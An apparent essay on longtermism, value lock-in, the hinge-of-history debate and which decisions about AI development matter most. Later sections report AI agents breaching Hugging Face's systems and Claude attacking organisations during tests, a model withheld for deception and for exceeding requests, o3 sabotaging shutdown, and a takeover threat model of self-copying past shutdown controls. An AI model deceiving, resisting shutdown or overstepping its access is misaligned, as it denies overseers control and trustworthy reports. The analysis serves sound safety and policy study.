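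Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual AI systems might drift, so they propose fresh copies, resets and supervision. No firm or nation has ever been able to bring back its founders unchanged to check its decisions. But copies share blind spots, so if the original system would fall for a clever but mistaken argument, every copy would too, and a majority vote wouldn't catch the error. The institution would have to block the argument before understanding it, and it's hard to see how it could do that reliably without also losing a lot of useful thinking.

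MacAskill's later essay answers part of Hanson's objection about rivals, since choices could last without any one group taking over if treaties held them in place or if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks a small lead could soon become decisive in an intelligence explosion, so he expects one country or alliance to end up far ahead. The two disagree here about how fast AI will improve and how widely the gains will spread, which can't be settled with historical evidence.

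### Can anyone predict which way the effects will go?

A critical review on the EA Forum, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, finds the case for the first two conditions surprisingly strong but finds no evidence for the third. If people became immortal, the future would certainly be different, but it might be better, because immortals would have longer to learn from their mistakes. The estimate that a third of the variance will disappear doesn't support the third condition either, because uncertainty can be resolved without anyone choosing the result, as in a coin toss.

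MacAskill argues that people who seize total power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that they would face less pressure to justify their moral views. These are good reasons to expect a permanent dictatorship to be worse than shared power. He says much less about whether immortality, self-modification or defence dominance would be good or bad overall.

Schwitzgebel shows how easily a plausible story can support the wrong conclusion. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction per century from 2% to 1.9%. Over 10,000 years, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%, so the war would seem worth starting. He uses this example to point out that nobody has a good way to test such stories against the ones longtermists prefer.

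This objection is weaker against efforts to keep options open than against efforts to install particular values. *On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, accepts that values could lock in but doubts that they would include concern for the distant future, because people favour themselves and those close to them. If that's right, an early lock-in would probably preserve narrow values, and delaying it would be worthwhile even for someone who doesn't know which values are best.

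Delay is also risky. In the book, MacAskill suggested a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. Hanson replied that any central power able to enforce such a period could also impose its own values permanently. MacAskill had already acknowledged part of this problem, which he called the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later.

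### Effects that last decades or centuries

Much of the practical case holds even if Schwitzgebel is right that people should ignore effects a billion years from now. He still supports work on AI risk for the sake of our grandchildren and, much more tentatively, of people living six hundred years from now. On that timescale, ordinary path dependence can produce many of the lasting effects, without anyone living forever or ruling the world. Jedlička expects early choices about training data, system design and whether companies release their models' weights to shape how AI develops later, much as early choices shaped the railways.

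## Is this period more decisive than others?

People can make choices with lasting effects in any century, so the possibility of lock-in doesn't by itself make the coming years special. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought they were, writing in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history." He believed that humanity was in its most dangerous and decisive period, and that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive and their descendants could then spread through the galaxy. But he never argued for this claim at length in print. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) states the claim precisely and concludes that it is probably false.

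### What makes a time influential

MacAskill defines how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do with a unit of resources spent then rather than invested. Investing includes buying shares and recruiting other altruists. Influence in this sense depends on what people know as well as what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

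The definition suits someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it for later. MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

Two views would support the claim that this period is more decisive than others. On the "time of perils" view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall once people learn to control dangerous technologies or settle other planets. The argument depends on that fall, because if the risk stayed high, humanity would probably not have a long future to protect. On the "value lock-in" view, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, will determine everything that follows.

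### The argument from low priors

Before looking at any evidence, MacAskill treats himself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. By the same rule, a Scot's chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, his chance of being among the million most influential people ever is 1 in 100 million. If humans settle even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could follow, and his chance would drop to 1 in a million trillion.

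Evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior, if it is strong enough:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false).

Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising its odds from 1:99,999,999 to 1:9. The evidence must therefore be about 11 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a good randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, this ratio is about 3, and statisticians conventionally call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments about AI and engineered viruses are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened, and MacAskill can't see why they should count for millions of times as much as a trial.

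He also finds the claim "fishy". If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards comes out in perfect order, people suspect that nobody shuffled it, even though a fair shuffle is equally unlikely to produce any other particular order. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. People notice the events of their own time more easily than those of other times, and those who want more work on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high.

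People have made this kind of claim before. The Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because it was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the blog post behind the paper, MacAskill supposed that just one century in the past 10,000 years would have looked like the hinge of history to the people in it. On that assumption, this century is at most 100 times as likely to look like the hinge if it is the hinge as if it isn't. That evidence would raise a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

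### If the future might be short

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called this period decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim includes an enormous future population. Anyone who knew that version to be true would have no need to worry about extinction this century.

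Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is enormous. Let N be the number of people alive now or later, in millions. The prior for being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/N over possible futures, E(1/N), which can be far larger than 1/E(N). Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior, no matter how many people live in the other futures. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

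The arithmetic is right, but the extra probability comes entirely from short futures. MacAskill had partly anticipated this in a note he added to the post in 2020. People who believe in a time of perils or in value lock-in usually think that if humanity acts wisely, it will have both a decisive present and an enormous future. They must therefore give a significant probability to both together. The random-draw rule still gives that combination an extremely low prior probability, so the rule itself needs examining.

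### Early people are not a random sample

If humanity dies out or permanently locks in its values in one century, no later century can be decisive, so early centuries are more likely to be decisive than late ones. Toby Ord made this argument in a comment on the 2019 post, using a formula from the mathematician Laplace. If something has an unknown but constant chance of happening in each period and hasn't happened in n periods, the formula gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it happens in the next.

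*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior chance that this one is the most decisive is roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to measure time in lives instead of years. About one in twenty people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the formula that he thinks fits better. The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be under each prior.

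| How the prior is set | What it is the probability of | Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, a trillion trillion people | Being among the million most influential | 1 in a million trillion | 110,000 trillion |
| Random draw, 100 trillion people | The same | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Random draw, 10% chance this generation is the last | The same | At least 1 in 77,000 | At most 8,600 |
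| Ord, counting centuries | A decisive event this century | 1 in 2,000 | 220 |
| Ord, counting lives | The same | 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 | 2 to 4 |

On Ord's last figures, evidence about as strong as that from one ordinary trial would be enough. Ord's and MacAskill's estimates differ partly because they are estimating different things. MacAskill pointed out that a lock-in event could happen this century without anyone alive being able to influence it.

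MacAskill also objected that Laplace's formula would have made the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. He added that its answer depends heavily on whether one starts counting at the origin of the species or at the Industrial Revolution. And if three people know they are the only people who will ever live, the formula gives them chances of being the most influential that add up to three quarters instead of one. Ord replied that he would use the formula only for events that rule out later ones, such as extinction, and not for every superlative. He also objected that MacAskill's rule leaves almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in next century, even after someone has looked at the evidence.

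A prior that favours early people doesn't necessarily favour the present. Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns that influence might follow, such as staying steady, rising, falling or peaking once, then allowed for the fact that earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. This gave a probability of more than 50% that the most influential moment has already passed, and about 2% that it will come in the next ten centuries.

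MacAskill agreed that people today live so unusually early in history that models in which earliness matters would outweigh his choice of prior. His paper sets the prior first and then treats earliness as evidence. Humanity lives on one planet, is small compared with what it could become, and has an economy that can't keep growing at its present rate. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be brief, and people are most likely to invent any critical technology during that period. MacAskill calls this the best argument that we live at the hinge of history, but notes that it applies equally well to the next few centuries. In 2019 he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, and said the numbers felt made up.

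Reasonable priors differ too much to settle the question, so the answer depends mostly on the evidence about AI.

### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's other argument, which is meant to work whatever the prior, is that knowledge is still growing, so people in the future should be able to do more good with the same resources than people can now. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They knew nothing of asteroid strikes or supervolcanoes, could have done nothing about them, and probably regarded slavery as natural. An altruist today would rather receive that person's money than have them spend it on the distant future. The same is true to a lesser degree of someone in 1970, before scientists had worked out the idea of nuclear winter.

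This conclusion seems odd at first, because past people shaped everything that present people are able to do. Mogensen explains that MacAskill avoids the problem by classing much of what past people could do for later generations as investment, which doesn't count towards influence. But the line between investment and direct spending is unclear. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, while shaping the values of a religion apparently counts as direct spending. If investment meant anything done for the sake of the distant future, all longtermist work would count as investment.

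Even if someone draws the line clearly, the choice between spending and investing depends on how the two compare at a given time, not on how much influence has grown. Suppose a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600 whether its owner spent or invested it, and does 10 units either way today. Influence has risen tenfold, yet someone choosing today has no reason to prefer either option. MacAskill's historical examples show that spending has become more effective, but he doesn't compare it with investing at the same point in time.

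Greater knowledge also helps only while a decision is still open, and the town's planners could do little with it once the streets were built. The inductive argument is a good reason to expect our successors to be better informed, but a weaker reason to leave them decisions that will be settled before they arrive.

### MacAskill's later view

In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had revised his position. He had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting: extending broad trends while doubting that the present is special, and reasoning from the details of how things work. He thought the second approach had done better on the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI progress.

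MacAskill now called the next five to ten years "a special time", because investment is growing AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would follow if AI then drove a century of technological progress in about a decade. At that pace, MacAskill said, the Manhattan Project would have taken three months and the Cuban Missile Crisis a little over a day, but people would have thought no faster than they actually did.

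This doesn't strictly contradict the 2020 paper, since a special decade need not be the most influential ever, and he already found rapid growth the most persuasive argument on the other side. But the change is large. In *Better Futures*, he expects a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century, and someone who expects that can't also think the arguments about AI are worth little more than a single trial.

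The record he cites supports his argument only moderately. He said he wished he had kept score formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records, mostly don't share his views on AI. His examples are also predictions about the next few years. They show that some people are good at spotting fast-moving trends, but the paper's objection was that nobody has a good record of judging which events matter in the long run.

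### Perhaps there is no decisive moment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give reasons to doubt that AI will produce a peak in influence, although everyone in this debate assumes that influence peaks at some point. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the phrase doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They use it to describe today's AI, predict AI's foreseeable future and recommend how to treat AI.

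Narayanan and Kapoor separate the development and adoption of a technology into stages that move at different speeds. In Narayanan's slides, language models are an invention, a code editor built on one is a product, and individuals who use it to make simple apps are early adopters. Organisations and habits then have to adapt, which can take decades. A sudden improvement in models therefore need not cause sudden change in society. In a companion essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. In the outline of the original essay, they recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can withstand many kinds of failure.

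Rapid progress in AI models doesn't refute this view, which is mainly about what happens after the invention. Narayanan and Kapoor were also unwilling to claim GPT-5 as support for their thesis when the model disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called it strange that interest in the thesis had surged after the model's release.

The view is weakest for effects that don't depend on society adapting first. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during testing, so no one had to adopt them first. An intelligence explosion would likewise begin inside AI companies, which can use their own inventions immediately.

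Normal technologies also have critical junctures. Britain's railway companies fought a "gauge war" over the distance between rails until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and Jedlička attributes the spread of a single standard largely to the Union's victory. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that past upheavals, including printing and nuclear weapons, eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. But people had to create those institutions, and the failed attempt at international control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946 shows that they can have little time to do so.

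*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a much darker future that also lacks a decisive moment. In Jedlička's summary, companies replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI in which citizens have no real part. A ministry might, for example, let AI draft its letters, then decide simple cases, then hard ones. It could easily reverse each step at the time, but after ten years nobody on the staff would know how to do the work, even though no official had chosen to give up control.

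In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička objects that feedback in such scenarios only ever makes things worse, whereas workers have historically resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters had already gone on strike over AI by 2023. The same decline is also unlikely to happen everywhere at once, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly. Jedlička thinks the reaction to the expected arrival of advanced AI could become strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives, in which case a gradual process would produce critical junctures of its own.

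He makes a good case that conflict is likely, but not that the people resisting would win. By his own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that the gradual path might continue for a long time before anything interrupts it. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and assume that AI-assisted security forces would keep it in check. If they are right, resistance can succeed only while governments still depend on human soldiers and police. The gradual scenario then contains a window of opportunity after all, though the window is long and its end may be hard to see.

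### What acting at a juncture requires

The case for acting at critical junctures requires a choice that has a good chance of changing something lasting and that will be harder to change later. People must also be able to tell, better than chance, which option is preferable. A vote next spring could meet these conditions even if this isn't the most influential time ever and someone in the distant future will have a better opportunity.

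MacAskill considered a weaker claim, which compares the present only with the next thousand years, the period over which people might plausibly pass on resources. He thought it more plausible but still unlikely, because the coming centuries may offer equally good opportunities. In *Q and A with Will MacAskill*, he said that decisions often depend on how influential this year is compared with a decade or a century from now. That is a demanding test for a donor who can spend money on anything at any time, but for someone who can help draft a testing law, the relevant comparison is with the few years before and after the legislature takes it up.

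Junctures of this kind are common, so the prior probability of being in one isn't tiny. If the rules for a technology were open to major change in 5 years out of every 50, the prior for any particular year would be 10%. Evidence nine times as likely at a juncture as at other times would raise that to 50%. A bill before a committee, a new regulator with no settled procedures or a treaty negotiation with a deadline might well be that informative.

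The weaker claim also justifies less. If this were the most influential time ever, altruists would have a reason to drop almost everything else. In the 2019 post, MacAskill allowed that even a 0.1% chance of this might be enough to put extinction and lock-in ahead of short-term projects. But that argument relies on multiplying a small and uncertain probability by an enormous value. A juncture in the rules for testing AI models is a reason to move people from work that can wait, provided the subject is important and not already crowded.

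## Which decisions about developing AI are expected to matter most?

Decisions made at critical junctures, such as a vote on a testing rule or a choice to let AI systems run a company's research, may differ greatly in importance. Nobody has been through a transition to advanced AI, so people who rank these decisions mostly have to reason about what each would change and whether the change could be reversed. Four of the leading candidates for the most important decisions concern how companies build AI.

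| Decision | Who makes it | When | What would be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far and how fast to hand AI research to AI systems | Heads of AI companies | Already under way | The loss of human researchers' influence over their employers |
| Whether to train, release or withhold a system whose safety is in doubt | Companies, with some oversight from regulators | With each new model | Harm done before the company withdraws the system |
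| Whether to publish a model's weights | Companies | With each new model | The publication itself |
| What written specifications tell AI systems to do when instructions, law and ethics conflict | Companies, and perhaps governments that buy from them | Now, with higher stakes once AI does important government work | Habits that later systems and their users inherit |

### Choosing the candidates

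In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described two ways to find the decisions about developing AI that matter most. One is to work out what would change in the decade after AI matches people at some crucial tasks, and what problems would follow. The other is to imagine a future with advanced AI that people would feel good about, then work backwards to how they might fail to reach it. He was looking for neglected problems about as important as AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, so his emphasis reflects neglect as well as importance.

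In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems "grand challenges", which they define as developments whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. On their scale, 0% is immediate, painless human extinction, and 100% is a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome.

Suppose a new surveillance technology gives a regime a 10% chance of permanently seizing 1% of all resources, and good handling would remove that chance. If the regime would waste those resources and others would have used them ideally, good handling is worth 10% × 1% = 0.1%, and the technology just qualifies.

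A development that left humanity with 99% of its resources would not count as an existential risk, which Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Grand challenges also differ from existential risks because they depend on which outcomes are probable, not just which remain possible. If people could overthrow a global dictatorship but almost certainly never would, humanity would keep its potential but still lose most of the future's expected value. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can also apply the idea of a grand challenge to that period alone.

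The definition shows how much MacAskill and Moorhouse think is at stake, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular problem qualifies, because nobody can measure the value of the future to the nearest 0.1%. Anyone who wants to influence a development also has to find a decision point within it, since a development is not itself a decision.

### A century of progress in a decade

Companies already use AI in AI research, though Genewein, Franklin and colleagues say in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that this automation has only just begun. A company might extend it through a series of decisions, letting AI systems write code, then choose experiments, then run whole projects that no employee follows closely. These decisions would matter most if they led to an intelligence explosion.

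MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI researchers of the same ability that a developer could run might grow 25-fold. In early 2025, the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these improved training more than tenfold a year, and developers could use that gain to make models of the same ability that need about a tenth of the computing power to run. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, which gives 10 × 2.5 = 25. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious tenfold annual increase, at which one AI system would become ten billion after a decade.

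As long as AI does little of the world's research, growth in AI research effort barely affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

To estimate how much extra effort would produce a century of progress in a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

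S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The model uses a λ of 0.75, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other, and a β of 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With these values, making technology advance ten times faster initially requires about 21.5 times as much effort (10^(1/0.75)). Effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, reaching about 620 times its original level after ten years (21.5 × 1.4^10).

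Their conservative scenario far exceeds this. In it, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human research effort, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, and the model gives more than 300 years' worth of progress.

Progress would be faster still if AI improved itself in a self-sustaining loop. Most inventions don't: the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, presumably helped Xerox's staff develop the next one, but the gain soon faded. For AI to sustain the loop, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, and this must hold through many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even.

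### Bottlenecks

The main objection is that research also needs equipment, physical work and time. MacAskill himself points out that AI might invent thousands of new drugs, but companies would still have to test them on people and get them approved. An ideal trial of how childhood diet affects life expectancy would take about 70 years, however many AI systems were available.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field. Huge advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for little progress in medicine. When experiments are scarce, AI systems could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the best ones and analysing the results.

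The reply works if physical inputs slow research only moderately. When MacAskill and Moorhouse give these inputs a 30% share of research and hold them fixed, thinking has to grow about 43% faster to have the same effect, which their conservative scenario easily allows. But in a footnote they consider a harsher model, in which researchers quickly run out of tasks they can do in parallel and each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to growth. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises annual technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6%. That is still more than ten times faster, but this calculation doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

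The harsher model is even less favourable than that figure suggests, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold each year, the decade produces about 70 years' worth of progress. Whether a century of progress fits into a decade therefore depends heavily on how much research can happen in parallel. But even 50 years' worth would require institutions to cope with change at five times the usual pace.

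Extra computing power may also add less ability than it has so far. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal step in ability needs exponentially more computing power, exponential growth in computing would produce only steady, linear progress. They call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, a strong assumption. Growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where AI research will flatten. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the importance of the whole decision because they expect society to adopt even very capable AI slowly.

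### What companies would find hard to take back

A company can switch off an AI research system, but it may not want to if its rivals keep theirs running. It may also have lost some of the people who would object to keeping it running. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed lines. Refusing works only while employers need these researchers, so they would have to organise before AI can do most of their jobs.

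MacAskill favours slowing an intelligence explosion, and told 80,000 Hours that economic growth of about 10% a year seemed a good rate to him. The paper discusses three ways to slow the explosion. A country with a comfortable lead would have room to be careful. Governments could require safety tests before release, though without international agreement this might help countries that don't require them. Developers could start the explosion earlier and spread it over a longer period, so that its fastest phase is slower. This is risky because it leaves less time to prepare, and the fastest phase may not end up slower.

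In a policy statement, OpenAI said it would argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. It quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution" because of rapid progress and the possibility of AI improving itself. Advocating international coordination is easier than slowing down alone, and the statement doesn't cover what OpenAI would do without it.

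### Releasing or withholding a doubtful system

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

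*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. That would have made its deception more dangerous, because someone who leaves an AI system to work alone has to rely partly on its own account of what it did.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, even though it was the first model the company had placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that stronger safeguards made that release acceptable. It withheld the later model because of that model's behavior, so a release decision can depend as much on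 whether a system does what people want as on what it can do.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Even a well-meaning company may lose customers if it waits and a competitor doesn't. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has since overhauled its controls but still has competitors.

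The decision to release a model also comes late in its development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and hadn't said when it would resume. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The agents that got into Hugging Face's systems did so during testing, so withholding a model from customers wouldn't have prevented that incident.

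A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually withdraw it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to a carmaker recalling a faulty car. They explain that withdrawal might fail for a more capable system with the wrong goals, because it could behave well until after its release, then copy itself elsewhere and compromise the systems meant to shut it down. Until AI can do this, most release decisions can be reversed, although any damage done before the withdrawal may be permanent.

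One company's restraint can matter even when its rivals are only months behind, if people use those months to fix a security flaw or if the rivals adopt the same standard.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has some power to check these decisions. Since August 2026, it has been able to investigate suspected violations of the EU's AI Act and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

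The European Commission may first use these powers in response to the Hugging Face breach and a separate incident in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

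The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies here, because both incidents happened during tests.

If the lawyers are right, any company could use AI for most of its research and keep the resulting systems in-house, and the Commission might have no power to fine it if something went wrong. European legislators could narrow the exemption later, but changing EU law usually takes years. How the Commission and the courts read the exemption could therefore determine whether any European regulator has a say in the automation of AI research while it is happening.

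### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. If a developer publishes the weights and someone then discovers that the model can help novices make a pathogen, the developer can correct its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded. Those people can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, and some will probably want to. Soon after GPT-4 came out, someone built ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to try to misalign more advanced systems on purpose.

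A developer can offer a model over the internet first and publish the weights a year later, when it knows more about how people misuse the model, but it can't take back weights it has already published. The option to wait is especially valuable because published models become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million when the developer publishes the weights would cost about $4,000 four years later, which many more people could afford.

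The same trend is a reason to doubt that any one publication matters much. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens, or word fragments, with GPT-3.5. By early 2025, people could use an openly available model with a better score on a standard test for about $0.04. If another developer is about to publish a similar model, holding back one set of weights delays access to such a model only briefly. Publication deserves the most care when it would give many people a dangerous ability they couldn't get otherwise.

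Keeping weights secret also has drawbacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if only a few people have access to the most capable AI advice, nobody else will be able to hold them accountable. They want broad access to that advice without access to particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. Publishing weights gives many people access but makes dangerous knowledge hard to block. A developer that keeps the weights secret and offers the model over the internet can block that knowledge, but it also decides who gets the advice.

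### When a president's order may break the constitution

A model specification is a document that describes how a developer wants its AI systems to behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to use it to work out in advance what AI should do in unusual, high-stakes situations. Their example is an AI system instructed to obey the US Constitution and follow the President's orders. Its developer would have to decide how confident the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

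Suppose the system manages troop movements, and the President orders soldiers into several cities on election day, citing a threat of violence. This might be a lawful response to a real threat or an attempt to frighten voters, and no court has ruled on it. Let p be the probability that the order is unconstitutional, C the harm from carrying out an unconstitutional order, and R the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when

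p × C > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + C).

If C is nine times R, the system should refuse whenever p is above 10%. If R is nine times C, perhaps because an attack is about to begin, it should refuse only when p is above 90%. A specification that only requires the system to refuse "clearly unconstitutional" orders doesn't set a threshold, so the threshold depends on what the system happened to learn in training.

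The system could also ask for the legal basis of the order, wait for a court, or carry out only the part that is plainly lawful. The specification then has to establish whose legal opinion counts, since the President's own lawyers will probably approve the order, and whether the system may do more than refuse, for example by alerting Congress. Giving the system more freedom to act would help against an unlawful order but would make its own mistakes more dangerous.

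Because copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice, a badly set threshold would lead every copy to make the same mistake. Someone who knows the threshold could also word an order to fall just below it, or split the order into steps that each look harmless.

Developers also choose how AI systems give everyday advice. A specification can encourage a system to flatter a politician or challenge them, and to help with any selfish request or only some. Developers can rewrite a specification quickly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think norms set for present systems could carry over to far more capable ones. By then, leaders used to obedient AI advisers might resist a change.

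Some AI safety advocates consider all this secondary, because a specification is useless if developers can't make a system follow it. The deceptiveness of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for their view, since OpenAI presumably didn't intend it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that specifications depend on alignment but deny that this makes them unimportant. Progress on alignment makes work on better specifications more useful, because systems become more likely to follow them.

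### Is AI takeover the only thing that matters?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which they associate with Eliezer Yudkowsky among others. On this view, the only decisions that matter are those about preventing AI takeover, because people will either fail to align superintelligence and permanently lose control, or succeed and use it to solve their other problems.

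*Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) argues that AI takeover is among the world's most pressing problems, though this is compatible with other decisions mattering about as much. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, and almost any such goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Millions of copies of a capable system, working together, might be able to overpower people. As an early warning sign, the paper cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow it.

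A simple model shows where the two views differ. Let p be the chance of a takeover, V the average value of a future without one on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that a future after a takeover is worth nothing. Then

expected value = (1 − p) × V.

If p is 20% and V is 100, reducing p by one percentage point adds 1 to the expected value, and no other change can increase it. If V is instead 40, the same reduction adds 0.4, while raising V by one point adds 0.8. The choice also depends on how hard each improvement is, but work unrelated to takeover could easily be better.

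Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view must therefore think V is already close to 100, presumably because they expect aligned superintelligence to help people fix whatever else goes wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, partly because some problems will arrive before that help does. Nobody can measure V, so MacAskill's guess that other problems are comparable to takeover also depends on his judgement of V.

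Both sides have reason to care how fast companies automate research and whether they release systems that deceive their developers, because both decisions affect the risk of takeover. They differ more over specifications. Someone who puts V near 100 mainly needs a specification to keep AI systems under human control and can leave the conflict between President and Constitution for later, while someone who puts V at 40 would want it resolved before any army relies on such a system.

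## Which decisions about power, AI rights and space are expected to matter most?

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders protects citizens only if their government chooses to buy it. Governments also decide what to promise rival states, whether an AI system can own property or vote, and who may claim resources beyond Earth. Companies have some influence over all these decisions, but legislatures, courts and diplomats will make most of them.

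### Control within a country

Anyone who seizes power needs thousands of other people to go along with it. When rebel troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, workers went on strike across Germany, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

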